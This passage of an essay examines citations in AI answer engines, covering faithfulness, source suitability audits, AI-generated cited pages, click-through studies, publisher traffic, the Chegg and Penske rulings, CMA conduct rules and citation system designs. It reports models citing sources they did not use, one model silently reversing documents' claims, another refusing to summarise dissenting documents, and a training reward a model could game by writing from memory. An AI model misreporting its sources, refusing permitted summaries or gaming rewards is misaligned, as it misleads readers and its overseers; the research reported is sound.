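*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mainly from memory when the retrieved text was noisy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for how well its cited passages supported its answers, compared with 0.758 for a system designed to correct its citations. But a low score is weak evidence that a model answered from memory, because a model that misread the passages or invented details would also score badly.

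Large models can also make the opposite mistake and repeat a false source that contradicts what they have learned. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote false documents about facts that five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reliably got right without them. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. In more realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. An answer that faithfully cites such a document would still misinform the reader.

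Training can even distort a model's account of a source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose claims either agreed or disagreed with established knowledge and social norms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents that agreed, but only 66.7% of those that disagreed. When the latter covered sensitive topics, Claude openly refused to summarise 46.6% of them, while a 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries without saying so. If an answer cited a document for the opposite of what it claims, the citation would be incorrect as well as unfaithful, so a good entailment check could catch it.

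A planting test on a commercial model would need a more careful control than the one for Qwen. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer repeatedly from the same search results, and whether it cited a particular page changed 15% of the time. This variation is about as large as the effect Khan and Bhuyan found by planting words.

### Does it matter if the citation is correct?

Whether the model used the source it cites doesn't matter to someone who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A reliable page is good evidence for the statement however the model came to cite it. People also write from memory and look for references afterwards. A historian who remembers the date of a treaty and then finds a book that confirms it has done nothing wrong.

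Whether the model used the source it cites matters more when someone needs to correct an error. If a chatbot cites a newspaper for an accusation against a dentist that actually came from the model's weights, the citation directs the dentist to a newspaper that can't fix the problem. It could also mislead a court trying to determine whether the accusation came from the newspaper or the chatbot's operator.

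Unfaithful citations would also make a poor basis for paying publishers. Selvam and Ghosh wrote two versions of pages with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 gave the structured version about half a citation more per answer, without citing more overall. They don't claim that the model relied on the structured version more. A publisher paid by citation could therefore earn more by changing a page's layout, even if the page contributed nothing extra to the answer.

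Wallat and colleagues argue that readers in law and medicine may find it hard to judge whether a complex document supports a statement. These readers have to trust that the model derived the statement from the document, and their trust is misplaced if the citation is unfaithful.

The most serious problem is probably that a model can cite only the sources that agree with what it already learned. Suppose a system retrieves five studies of a drug, and two find it safe while three find it harmful. A model that learned the drug is safe could say so from memory and cite the two studies that agree. Both citations would be correct and would pass an entailment check. A patient could read both studies and still not learn that the system had retrieved three others.

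## Which sources do AI answers point to?

The system could leave out those three studies even if it relied entirely on the pages it retrieved. Suppose it reads all five, bases its answer on the two that found the drug safe, and cites both. Both citations are correct and faithful, but the system has still decided which studies the patient hears about.

According to *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four. The uncited pages may have added nothing to the answer, but readers can't tell whether they did.

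A citation can also be faithful to a poor source. If a company claims that its supplement cures insomnia, an answer engine can repeat the claim accurately and cite the company's page.

### Does the provider matter more than the model?

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI answers rely on an unsuitable kind of source. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer forums on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. The resulting dataset, CITETRACE, contains 761,495 citations that the researchers could check.

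A language model sorted the questions by subject and the sources by type, such as official institution, research paper, company page or blog. Each combination of subject and source type had a score from 1 to 5, and panels of specialists had reviewed these scores. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Of the citations, 27.1% were unsuitable, meaning they scored 1 or 2. The rate was nearly twice as high for subjects that affect people's health or money as for others.

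This method scores the type of source, not the page itself, so a cardiologist's blog gets the same score as a wellness influencer's. In a study of German health searches, AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* reports that Google made a similar point in reply, saying that health authorities and licensed professionals also publish there. That's true, but the reader still has to work out who made the video.

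The models differed widely. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations led to unsuitable sources, compared with 30.1% of Claude Haiku's. But 42.3% of GPT-5's citations failed to support its statements, compared with 12.3% of Claude Haiku's. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between citing suitable sources and citing sources that support the statements. However, models from the same provider behaved alike, so the evidence amounts to little more than five independent cases. It doesn't show that an operator has to give up one quality to get the other.

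Readers can't see these differences in the text of an answer. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, most of which didn't support the statements they were cited for.

Seo and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in source suitability to the provider, and 88% of the variation in whether sources support the answer. The calculation is

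$$\text{provider's share} = \frac{\text{variation between providers}}{\text{total variation between models}}$$

These percentages appear to describe differences between the ten models' average scores, not between individual citations. Sorting ten models into five groups at random would explain about 44% of the variation on average, because $(5-1)/(10-1) \approx 0.44$. The 96% result is still striking, but less so than it first appears.

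Models from the same company can also differ. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cited unsuitable sources about 14% of the time, nearly twice as often as GPT-5.

Seo and colleagues suspect that the providers' search systems explain most of the differences. Perplexity's two models fit this explanation, since the one that reasons before answering had far fewer unsupported citations (18.0% against 34.1%) but hardly more suitable sources. To separate the effect of the search system from the way each company trains its models, researchers would need to run the same model with different providers' search systems.

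### Are the sources worse than ordinary search results?

Ranked search also favours some sources over others, so the useful question is how the two selections differ. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. For the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources, they measured how similar the lists were:

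$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two lists of pages is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of nine pages that share three pages score 0.2. The average overlap was 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google Search, 0.16 between Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three.

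A low score doesn't mean either list is bad. In a smaller test using a measure that gives more weight to top results, Google and Bing had even less in common than Google Search and AI Overviews did in the main study.

Grossman and colleagues also found that the AI products relied less than Google Search on popular sites and on government and educational institutions. The top result in Google Search came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than Google Search did.

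*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about popularity. In 24,000 queries run across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, AI search linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than traditional search did. The two studies used different queries and dates, and Google may have changed its system in between. Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches found that citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated than links on the first page of results. The five most common sites accounted for 20.0% of the citations and 47.0% of the links.

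Researchers also disagree about credibility:

| Audit | Compared with | Result for the AI answers' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Traditional search results | More low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones |
| Xu and colleagues | The whole first page | More credible (0.73 against 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1) |
| Xu and colleagues | The top three results | Slightly less credible (0.74 against 0.75) |
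| Agnoli and colleagues | The top five results for health questions | Slightly worse on four of six criteria, no different on two |
| Grossman and colleagues | The first page for questions about US politicians | 11.4% of rated sources questionable, against 10.6% |

Much of the disagreement depends on which search results the researchers count. In Xu and colleagues' sample, half of all first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14.2% of AI Overview citations. These links lower the average for the whole page, but many of them appear further down, where fewer people look. The top few results are therefore a fairer comparison, and AI Overviews do slightly worse than those results.

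Even a small average difference can change which sources a particular reader sees. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five search results for health questions. The overviews more often cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary search more often returned institutions such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

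Some cited pages don't rank well for the user's query. Search Engine Journal reports an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 36% of the pages cited in AI Overviews were outside the top 100 results. Query fan-out probably explains some of this, because a page can rank highly for one of the extra searches that the user never sees. Xu and colleagues found that cited sites missing from the first page of search results were slightly more credible than the others.

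Ranked search still lets readers compare several results for themselves, an advantage that Shah and Bender stressed. An AI Overview displays only three of its sources unless the reader asks for more. Grossman and colleagues found that a third of the overviews on debate questions, such as whether to reform immigration laws, opened by answering yes or no. A ranked list gives no such answer, though it can be biased too, and many people never look beyond its first few results.

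### How many of the sources did AI write?

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

Pangram is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they generated with recent models, and it made no mistakes. They then collected 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram classified 33 of these as human-written, a miss rate of 31.4% if AI wrote all 105.

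If Pangram misses the same share of all AI-generated pages and never flags human-written ones, the true figure would be about $0.16/0.686$, or 23%. But those seven sites may not be typical, and people may have written some of the 105 articles. Text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited is also harder to classify than the texts in the cleaner test.

The label doesn't measure quality either. Some flagged pages came from PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research. A sound paper whose author used a chatbot to improve the English could get the same label as a made-up article about a miracle diet.

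The engines differed here too. AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. (These shares appear to include pages that the researchers couldn't read, so they aren't directly comparable with the overall 16%.)

Most of the AI-generated pages came from sites that the engines rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. An operator could avoid most AI-generated pages by relying on well-known sites, but would also exclude small sites run by people who know their subject.

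*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI Overviews cite AI-generated pages more readily than human-written ones. The researchers used real searches on subjects such as health and finance and accounted for each page's search rank. AI Overviews still cited AI-generated pages more readily, mainly because of citations to pages outside the search results the researchers had retrieved.

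Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, which appears to describe the same project, covers 29,000 searches. AI-generated pages made up 7.7% of citations to the top 100 search results and 12.8% of citations to pages outside the top 100. Lambert works for Originality.ai, which sells the detector used in the study and so benefits from public concern about AI-generated text.

AI-generated pages may be more likely to address a narrow question directly because they are cheap to produce in large numbers, so these results don't show that Google's system favors machine-written prose. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI had generated 12% of the articles in Google Search by May 2024, so ranked search has the same problem.

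The share of cited pages that count as AI-generated depends heavily on the definition. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* classifies 87.8% of cited pages as at least AI-assisted, a category too broad to be much help to someone trying to avoid bad pages.

### Pages written to win citations

Publishers and marketers have long adapted their pages to rank well in search engines, and they now do the same to appear in AI answers. Microsoft's *Understand Your Influence in AI Answers* promotes a tool that shows companies when AI answers cite their pages. It warns that a company can rank first in search and still be "effectively invisible" to someone who asks an AI assistant for a skincare routine.

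A common piece of advice is to make each passage understandable by itself. Silktide, a web software company, points out that a system may retrieve a fragment of a page without the heading or paragraph that explains it. Self-contained passages can help human readers too, but the advice gives writers a reason to leave out qualifications that make a passage less tidy. Selvam and Ghosh's experiment with GPT-5.4 suggests that layout may also matter.

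Allaham and Diakopoulos mention a less innocent method, in which brands publish AI-generated lists of the "best" products and put themselves first. If an answer engine reports such a list accurately, as it may, its citation would pass an entailment check even though the ranking is an advertisement.

Grossman and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably optimise their pages for AI answers. When they ran the same query twice, the two lists of sources had an average similarity of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search. Even changing "what is" to "what's" could alter the sources. A company can't count on appearing in any particular answer, but if it publishes hundreds of pages, it needs only some of them to be cited.

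### Blocked publishers and copies

A publisher can use its robots.txt file to tell Google not to use its pages for Gemini's training or answers. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers that do this, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*. Gemini cited none of them in the study. AI Overviews cited sites with this block less often than ordinary search listed them, although Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews.

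Paywalls may have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues found paywalls on fewer than 1% of the pages cited in AI Overviews, but didn't report how common they were among ordinary search results.

If an engine can't use a Reuters report, it can still cite a free site that has copied or summarised it. In its test, the Tow Center found links to copied news articles, but Grossman and colleagues did not measure which pages replaced the missing publishers. The replacements may well be worse on average, since Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers.

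Citing a copy also weakens accountability, because the citation leads readers to someone who didn't do the reporting and may not be able to defend it.

### When a false claim becomes its own evidence

In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, an AI Overview said Paul had won. Grossman and colleagues traced the claim to a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. The overview cited several sources, but only that post said Paul had won. A reader who counted the links would have thought the claim much better supported than it was.

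AI-generated pages can make this problem harder to detect. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' study, factually.co was one of the sites with the most AI-generated pages. It is a self-described "AI-powered research tool" and carries a disclaimer that it isn't perfect. When an answer engine cites one of the site's pages, a reader may take the page for independent confirmation, although it could contain the same kinds of error as the answer.

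Suppose a chatbot invents the claim that Nora Quill has lost her licence, and a website that automatically generates profiles of dentists repeats it. Another answer engine can then retrieve the profile and cite it correctly and faithfully. If more websites copy the claim, the next answer may have four or five citations, all traced to one invented sentence. None of these audits followed a claim through the whole cycle, so nobody knows how often this happens. It would be worse for Quill than the newspaper's mistake, because she would have to get several pages corrected and there would be no original article to retract.

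## Do readers follow the links, and what happens to publishers if they do not?

A patient who opened all of those citations might notice that the pages repeat the same sentence about Quill, but few people open even one. Unless readers click on them, citations can't help readers catch an answer engine's mistakes or bring visitors to the sites that supply its facts.

### How often do people click?

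The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew studied 900 American adults who had installed an app that recorded their browsing. It collected the 68,879 different Google searches they made in March 2025 and ran each one again in April to see what the results page contained. It inferred what each person had clicked from the next address they visited. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

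| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Stopped browsing | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The 1% is approximate. Pew recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted the click towards the summary. Some summaries had probably also changed by April. These errors are much too small to mean that most people check the sources.

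People who search without an AI summary rarely check sources either, since they clicked a result on only 15% of visits. A click doesn't prove that someone checked a claim, because they may have just wanted to read more.

Surveys suggest that readers follow links more often than browsing data indicate. In a 2025 survey by Oxford's Reuters Institute in six countries, about a third of the people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Observed browsing is better evidence, because people may remember the times they clicked more readily than the times they didn't.

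Pew's comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the summaries caused. The data are observational and can't support causal claims, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same figures. Summaries appeared on only 8% of searches with one or two words, but on 53% of those with ten or more. Many short searches are the name of a website the person already intends to visit. These would usually end in a click with or without a summary, so the comparison exaggerates how much summaries reduce clicks.

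A randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Pew's figures give a difference of 47% ($(15-8)/15 \approx 0.47$). The two studies may differ in other ways, but the experiment suggests that most of the gap Pew observed is a real effect. Users in the experiment did not report being more satisfied when they had the summaries.

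All of Pew's data come from March 2025. Google has since moved more links next to the text they support, so more people may now open them.

### Do citations make people too trusting?

Citations can affect how much readers believe an answer even if most readers never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more with citations, even random ones.

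In a study by Ding and colleagues, people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This could mean that checking exposed problems, or that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. The researchers controlled which citations were shown but not who opened them, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations are important for building trust. Their findings also suggest that an operator can gain trust by adding irrelevant links if few people open them.

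But sources can also make people more careful. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that participants were less likely to rely on a chatbot's wrong answers when it provided sources. Their study measured reliance, while Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the answers. People might say they trust a cited answer and still open the source before using it, at least in an experiment that asks for the right answer.

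Showing people where an answer is most likely to be wrong also seems to help. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft Research, asked people to compare products using an AI search tool that sometimes gave false information. Participants who saw colours marking the parts of the answer where the model's confidence was lower noticed the false information considerably more often. Ordinary citation markers don't show which claims are doubtful, because they look the same beside every claim.

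The evidence on clicks supports the Munich court's refusal to excuse a false statement because readers could check it.

### Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

Newspaper readers rarely check the articles they read. They rely on editors, rival reporters and the people in the story to point out errors. Perhaps answer engines could work the same way, with a few careful people checking answers for everyone else.

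This works well when everyone reads the same text. Suppose each reader has an independent 1% chance of opening the source of a false claim. The probability that at least one of $n$ readers opens it is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

This is about 63% for 100 readers and about 95% for 300. On a popular web page, somebody will soon find the error, and a single correction protects every later reader.

But people who use an answer engine don't all see the same text. If a false claim appears in only one answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody opens its source. If the engine repeats the claim often, somebody will probably discover the error, but the operator still has to find the cause and stop every version of the claim.

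A person who finds an error also needs a way to report it. During a British consultation on Google's use of publishers' content, some respondents asked for a complaints process for misattributed material. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), declined to require one. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that Google might have to handle complaints from a significant fraction of the several billion websites in its index. Google pointed to its existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which may reveal a common fault but don't give the person complaining a reply.

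Expert checkers are most useful when they have a reason to look at a particular answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers tried to find the decisions cited against their client and couldn't. Most answers have no opposing side to check them, and Nora Quill doesn't see what chatbots tell her patients.

Auditors can estimate how often a product makes unsupported claims, which may embarrass its operator into improving it. But they can't warn individual readers of those claims, such as a parent who has just read that a child with a bumped head should be kept awake. Automated tools can check far more answers, but they misjudge many of them.

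Outside auditors also lack the operator's data. The CMA considered having Google publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and that publishers couldn't act on the figures. The CMA dropped the idea, partly because nobody could compare Google with rivals that didn't publish theirs, which is a good reason to ask the rivals for figures too. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure accuracy.

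### Who maintains the sources?

Retrieval keeps answers up to date by relying on other people to update their pages. An answer engine can give the current number of Saturn's moons because organisations such as NASA and DLR maintain pages about them. Both receive public money, so they can do this even if nobody visits, but a local newspaper usually needs advertisers or subscribers. If the newspaper closes, nobody is left to correct its mistaken article about Quill, although an engine may still retrieve a copy.

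Readers can help keep a source going by motivating its contributors as well as by bringing in money. Pew Research Center found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in AI summaries, together making up 15% of the sources listed. These sites depend on large numbers of contributors, many of them unpaid, who may care whether anyone sees their work. After mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, contributors elsewhere could still edit it but had lost much of their audience. Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that these contributors reduced their contributions by more than 40%.

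Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages in the hope of getting visitors, and many say they now get fewer. Digital Content Next, an American trade association, collected figures from 19 of its members over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Their visits from Google Search had fallen by a median of 10% from a year earlier. These are real traffic figures, but they come from a small group that is campaigning on the issue, and they don't separate the effect of AI summaries from changes in ranking or in demand for the members' articles.

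Google disputes that its summaries have reduced overall traffic to websites. Its spokesman José Castañeda told the Columbia Journalism Review that people use Search more because they find AI Overviews helpful, and that Google sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day. That figure doesn't show whether clicks are rising or falling. In August 2025 Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year, but she gave no figures that outsiders could check.

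Both accounts could be true. Summaries may reduce the number of clicks per search while people make more searches. Let $a$ be the share of searches with a summary and $r$ the reduction in clicks on those searches. If searches with and without summaries would otherwise have received equally many clicks, the number of searches has to grow by

$$\frac{1}{1-ar} - 1$$

to keep the total stable. With summaries on 18% of searches and a 38% reduction in clicks, this is about 7%. If summaries appeared on half of all searches, it would be about 23%.

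Even a stable total number of visits wouldn't help every publisher, because people might visit more forums and shops while reading fewer encyclopedia entries and news reports, whose main facts fit easily into a summary. Google also argues that visits from AI features can be more valuable than other visits. Publishers have found this hard to test because they couldn't separate the two.

One response to lost visits is to pay publishers directly. Google has begun a pilot with roughly 100 of them, covering AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Abu-Fadel writes in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (2026) that the payments depend on whether a publisher's content "significantly contributes" to an answer.

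This is somewhat at odds with Google's statement to the CMA that it is inherently difficult to determine what makes a "significant contribution" to a response. Google may have a rough measure that it considers good enough for an experiment but not for a legal duty, in which case publishers would need to know how it works.

### Why did the American antitrust suits fail?

Chegg, which sells educational services, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025. Both said AI Overviews had reduced traffic to their sites. Chegg also alleged that Google had scraped its educational material and that Gemini could essentially recreate it, according to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026).

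The publishers' main complaint was that to appear in Google Search, they also had to let Google use their pages for AI answers without payment. They called this *reciprocal dealing*, in which a company provides something only if the other side supplies something in return. Google replied that it has no duty to index publishers' content on the terms they prefer.

On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits in Washington. He held that the companies had shown no agreement to exchange content for visitors. They only expected Google to send them traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement", as Bryant (2026) quotes him in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. In Mehta's view, this was simply how a general search engine works.

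According to 久遠's article for a Japanese trade site, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (2026), the companies also failed to show that Google had *tied* two separate products together. Their claim of attempted monopolisation failed because they had defined the market too vaguely. Mehta did not rule on the state-law claims.

Mehta had explained his view of tying in March, when he dismissed a similar suit by local news publishers. Tying normally means a seller makes customers buy one product to get another. Press Gazette reports that he did not consider the arrangement tying, "coercive or not", because the publishers were supplying content to Google rather than buying a second product from it. He also accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products.

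The publishers lost without a trial on whether Google's summaries had taken their visitors. Judge Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to creators whose work Google repurposes without payment, but that antitrust law can't replace legislation on the economic harm innovation may cause.

The reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, because Google never promised publishers a particular number of visitors. But it also shows how little protection publishers had. They provided pages and Google sent visitors as a matter of custom, which Google could change by redesigning its results page.

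Chegg and Penske can appeal. The ruling also leaves copyright claims open, and Abu-Fadel notes that another appeals court recently upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross.

### What does the United Kingdom require?

British law gives the CMA a more direct way to intervene. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having *strategic market status* in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on Google's conduct without first proving a violation. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed a rule to protect publishers.

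Google must let publishers keep their pages out of its generative AI without leaving ordinary search. The opt-out covers training, including fine-tuning, and *grounding*, the CMA's term for basing an answer on retrieved pages. For AI features in search, publishers must be able to withhold a single page or a whole directory from grounding. Google may not rank a publisher lower in ordinary search for opting out. It must also tell publishers whether a visitor came from an AI feature, so they can judge what those visits are worth.

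The rule also requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. The CMA wants users to be able to check whether an answer is true. But Google may take "design aesthetics" and the user's experience into account, which gives it a good deal of freedom.

Google opposed this part of the rule. It said it already had good reasons to credit its sources, and that the requirement could reduce clicks to publishers. It also said that having to name every source that made a significant contribution might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA removed the wording about significant contributions, partly because such sources are technically difficult to identify.

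This was probably realistic, but it weakens the requirement. The CMA says attribution will help people understand which sources "informed" an answer. Without a test of whether a source contributed to the answer, Google might satisfy the rule by linking to pages that merely contain the same information.

The opt-out may also be less useful than it sounds, because a publisher has little bargaining power unless its material is hard to replace or many others withdraw too. If a newspaper withdraws a story that ten other sites have covered, Google can cite one of them instead, and the newspaper loses whatever visits the citation would have brought. Withdrawing an exclusive investigation, by contrast, could deprive Google of something valuable.

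The CMA hopes the opt-out will help publishers negotiate payment, but it hasn't required Google to pay. In March, the Knight-Georgetown Institute argued in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) that the CMA's proposals did not address the causes of Google's market power. Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as the opt-out but less proportionate, and that someone would still have to monitor what Google did with the pages internally.

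Most of the rule was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to provide the opt-out for single pages. The rule applies to AI answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year. The CMA did not require an independent audit at the start, though it can commission one later.

Two weeks after the publisher rule, the CMA imposed the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). Under it, Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This could matter to a publisher that stays in AI answers but suspects Google of favouring its own sites.

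The European Commission has also been investigating since December 2025 whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. The CMA has said it will take developments in that case into account. The Commission may not face the obstacle that defeated Chegg and Penske, because EU law can prohibit a dominant company from imposing unfair terms even if the other side never agreed to an exchange.

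## Which designs keep more of the accountability of a link?

A regulator can require an operator to attribute its answers to sources, but how much readers can check depends on how the operator builds the system. The operator decides how much of the text a model writes and what the software checks before readers see it.

Voting rules are a good test of these choices because an official source exists and a mistake can keep someone's vote from being counted. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match official records can still confirm the signature after Election Day. State law used to allow five business days if a federal office was on the ballot, but a temporary law changed the limit to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. The 2026 deadline was therefore Sunday 8 November, not Tuesday 10 November.

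*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six AI models in June 2026 with questions like this in English and Spanish. Five gave the old Arizona deadline in at least one language.

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | The operator misstating a page | The links may lead to poor or outdated pages | Readers do all the reading |
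| Verbatim quotation with a link | Errors in rewording | The quotation may be outdated or leave out an exception | It can't explain or combine pages |
| Selecting passages before writing | Irrelevant text distracting the model | The selection may drop something the answer needs | Extra processing for each passage |
| Citations to exact sentences | Readers having to search a long page | The exception may be in the next sentence | More work for the model, and often special training |
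| Checking after generation | Many unsupported statements | The source may be wrong, or the answer incomplete | Slower answers that may leave out true statements |

### Links and quotations

A links-only system finds and ranks pages but writes nothing about them. A voter who opens the election office's page reads the office's own words and knows whom to contact if they are wrong. The operator still chooses the links, and could put a page with the old deadline first.

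Google's AI search results came close to this design in early 2026. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, was collecting answers to voters' questions for its study *AI and Elections* (2026) when, around 2 February, many of the answers changed from written summaries to lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of answers that mentioned the state's election site fell from 55.6% to zero.

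That fall sounds worse than it was, because the new format had no text in which to mention anything. The lists still contained between one and two links to state government sites on average. What voters lost was guidance on which link to open first. (When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, its reasons included fewer hallucinations and making AI search more profitable. A model's account of its operator's motives is weak evidence of either.)

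A quotation saves the voter from finding the right paragraph. To keep the wording exact, the software can copy the words from the stored page. Alternatively, the model can choose the quotation, and the software can search the page for those exact words and reject the quotation if they aren't there. This check takes almost no time and prevents rewording errors. But a quotation from the older Arizona law would pass it and still give the wrong deadline. Where a quotation starts and stops also matters, as Google's snippet about Colin O'Kroley showed.

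### Selecting passages before writing

Irrelevant passages can distract a model when it writes an answer. One remedy is to select the useful material first and give the model only that. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *VeriCite*, using five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The system reduced each retrieved passage to verbatim extracts, and the model then wrote a cited answer from them.

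The results were disappointing. Averaged over four sets of questions, all five models gave fewer correct answers from extracts than from the full passages. Their citations were also worse, as measured by *citation F1*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The extracts probably left out details that the answers needed. In the Arizona case, a system might keep the sentence with the number of days and drop the one saying which elections it applies to. Readers also can't see what the system rejected, so they can't tell whether it was irrelevant or inconvenient.

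### Citing the exact sentence

A link to a long page gives the reader a lot to search through. To cite more precisely, the software can number the sentences in the retrieved text and have the model cite those numbers. The interface then opens the page with the cited sentences highlighted.

*SelfCite* (2025) compares how narrowly several models cite when answering questions about long documents. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens and Claude 3 Sonnet's 132, but their citation F1 scores were about the same (65.6 and 67.2). These are old models, but the comparison suggests that a system can give people much less to read without citing less accurately.

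A narrow citation helps readers check whether a sentence supports a claim, but it also makes it easier to miss the exception that follows. A reader who lands on "five business days" has little reason to look for a second law. The interface should therefore also show some of the surrounding text. Highlighting a sentence doesn't show that the model used it.

### Does training reward support or influence?

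Developers can train models to cite better, but the result depends on what the training rewards. In the experiments on search agents, rewarding correct answers alone did not make citations detectably more faithful. A developer could instead reward citations that a person or an entailment check judges to support their statements. That reward depends only on whether the cited page supports the statement, so a model could earn the full reward by writing from memory and then finding a page that agrees.

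*SelfCite* describes a reward that comes closer to influence. Suppose a model has written a statement $s$ from a set of source sentences $C$, and cites some of them, $E$. The software removes the cited sentences and measures how much less probable the statement becomes. It then gives the model only the cited sentences and measures how well the statement's probability holds up. The reward is the sum of the two measurements:

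$$\big[\log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C)\big] = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)$$

A citation scores well if the statement is probable given only the cited sentences and improbable when they are removed. Researchers use the same removal test to estimate a passage's influence. This scoring method needs no human labels, and it raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points.

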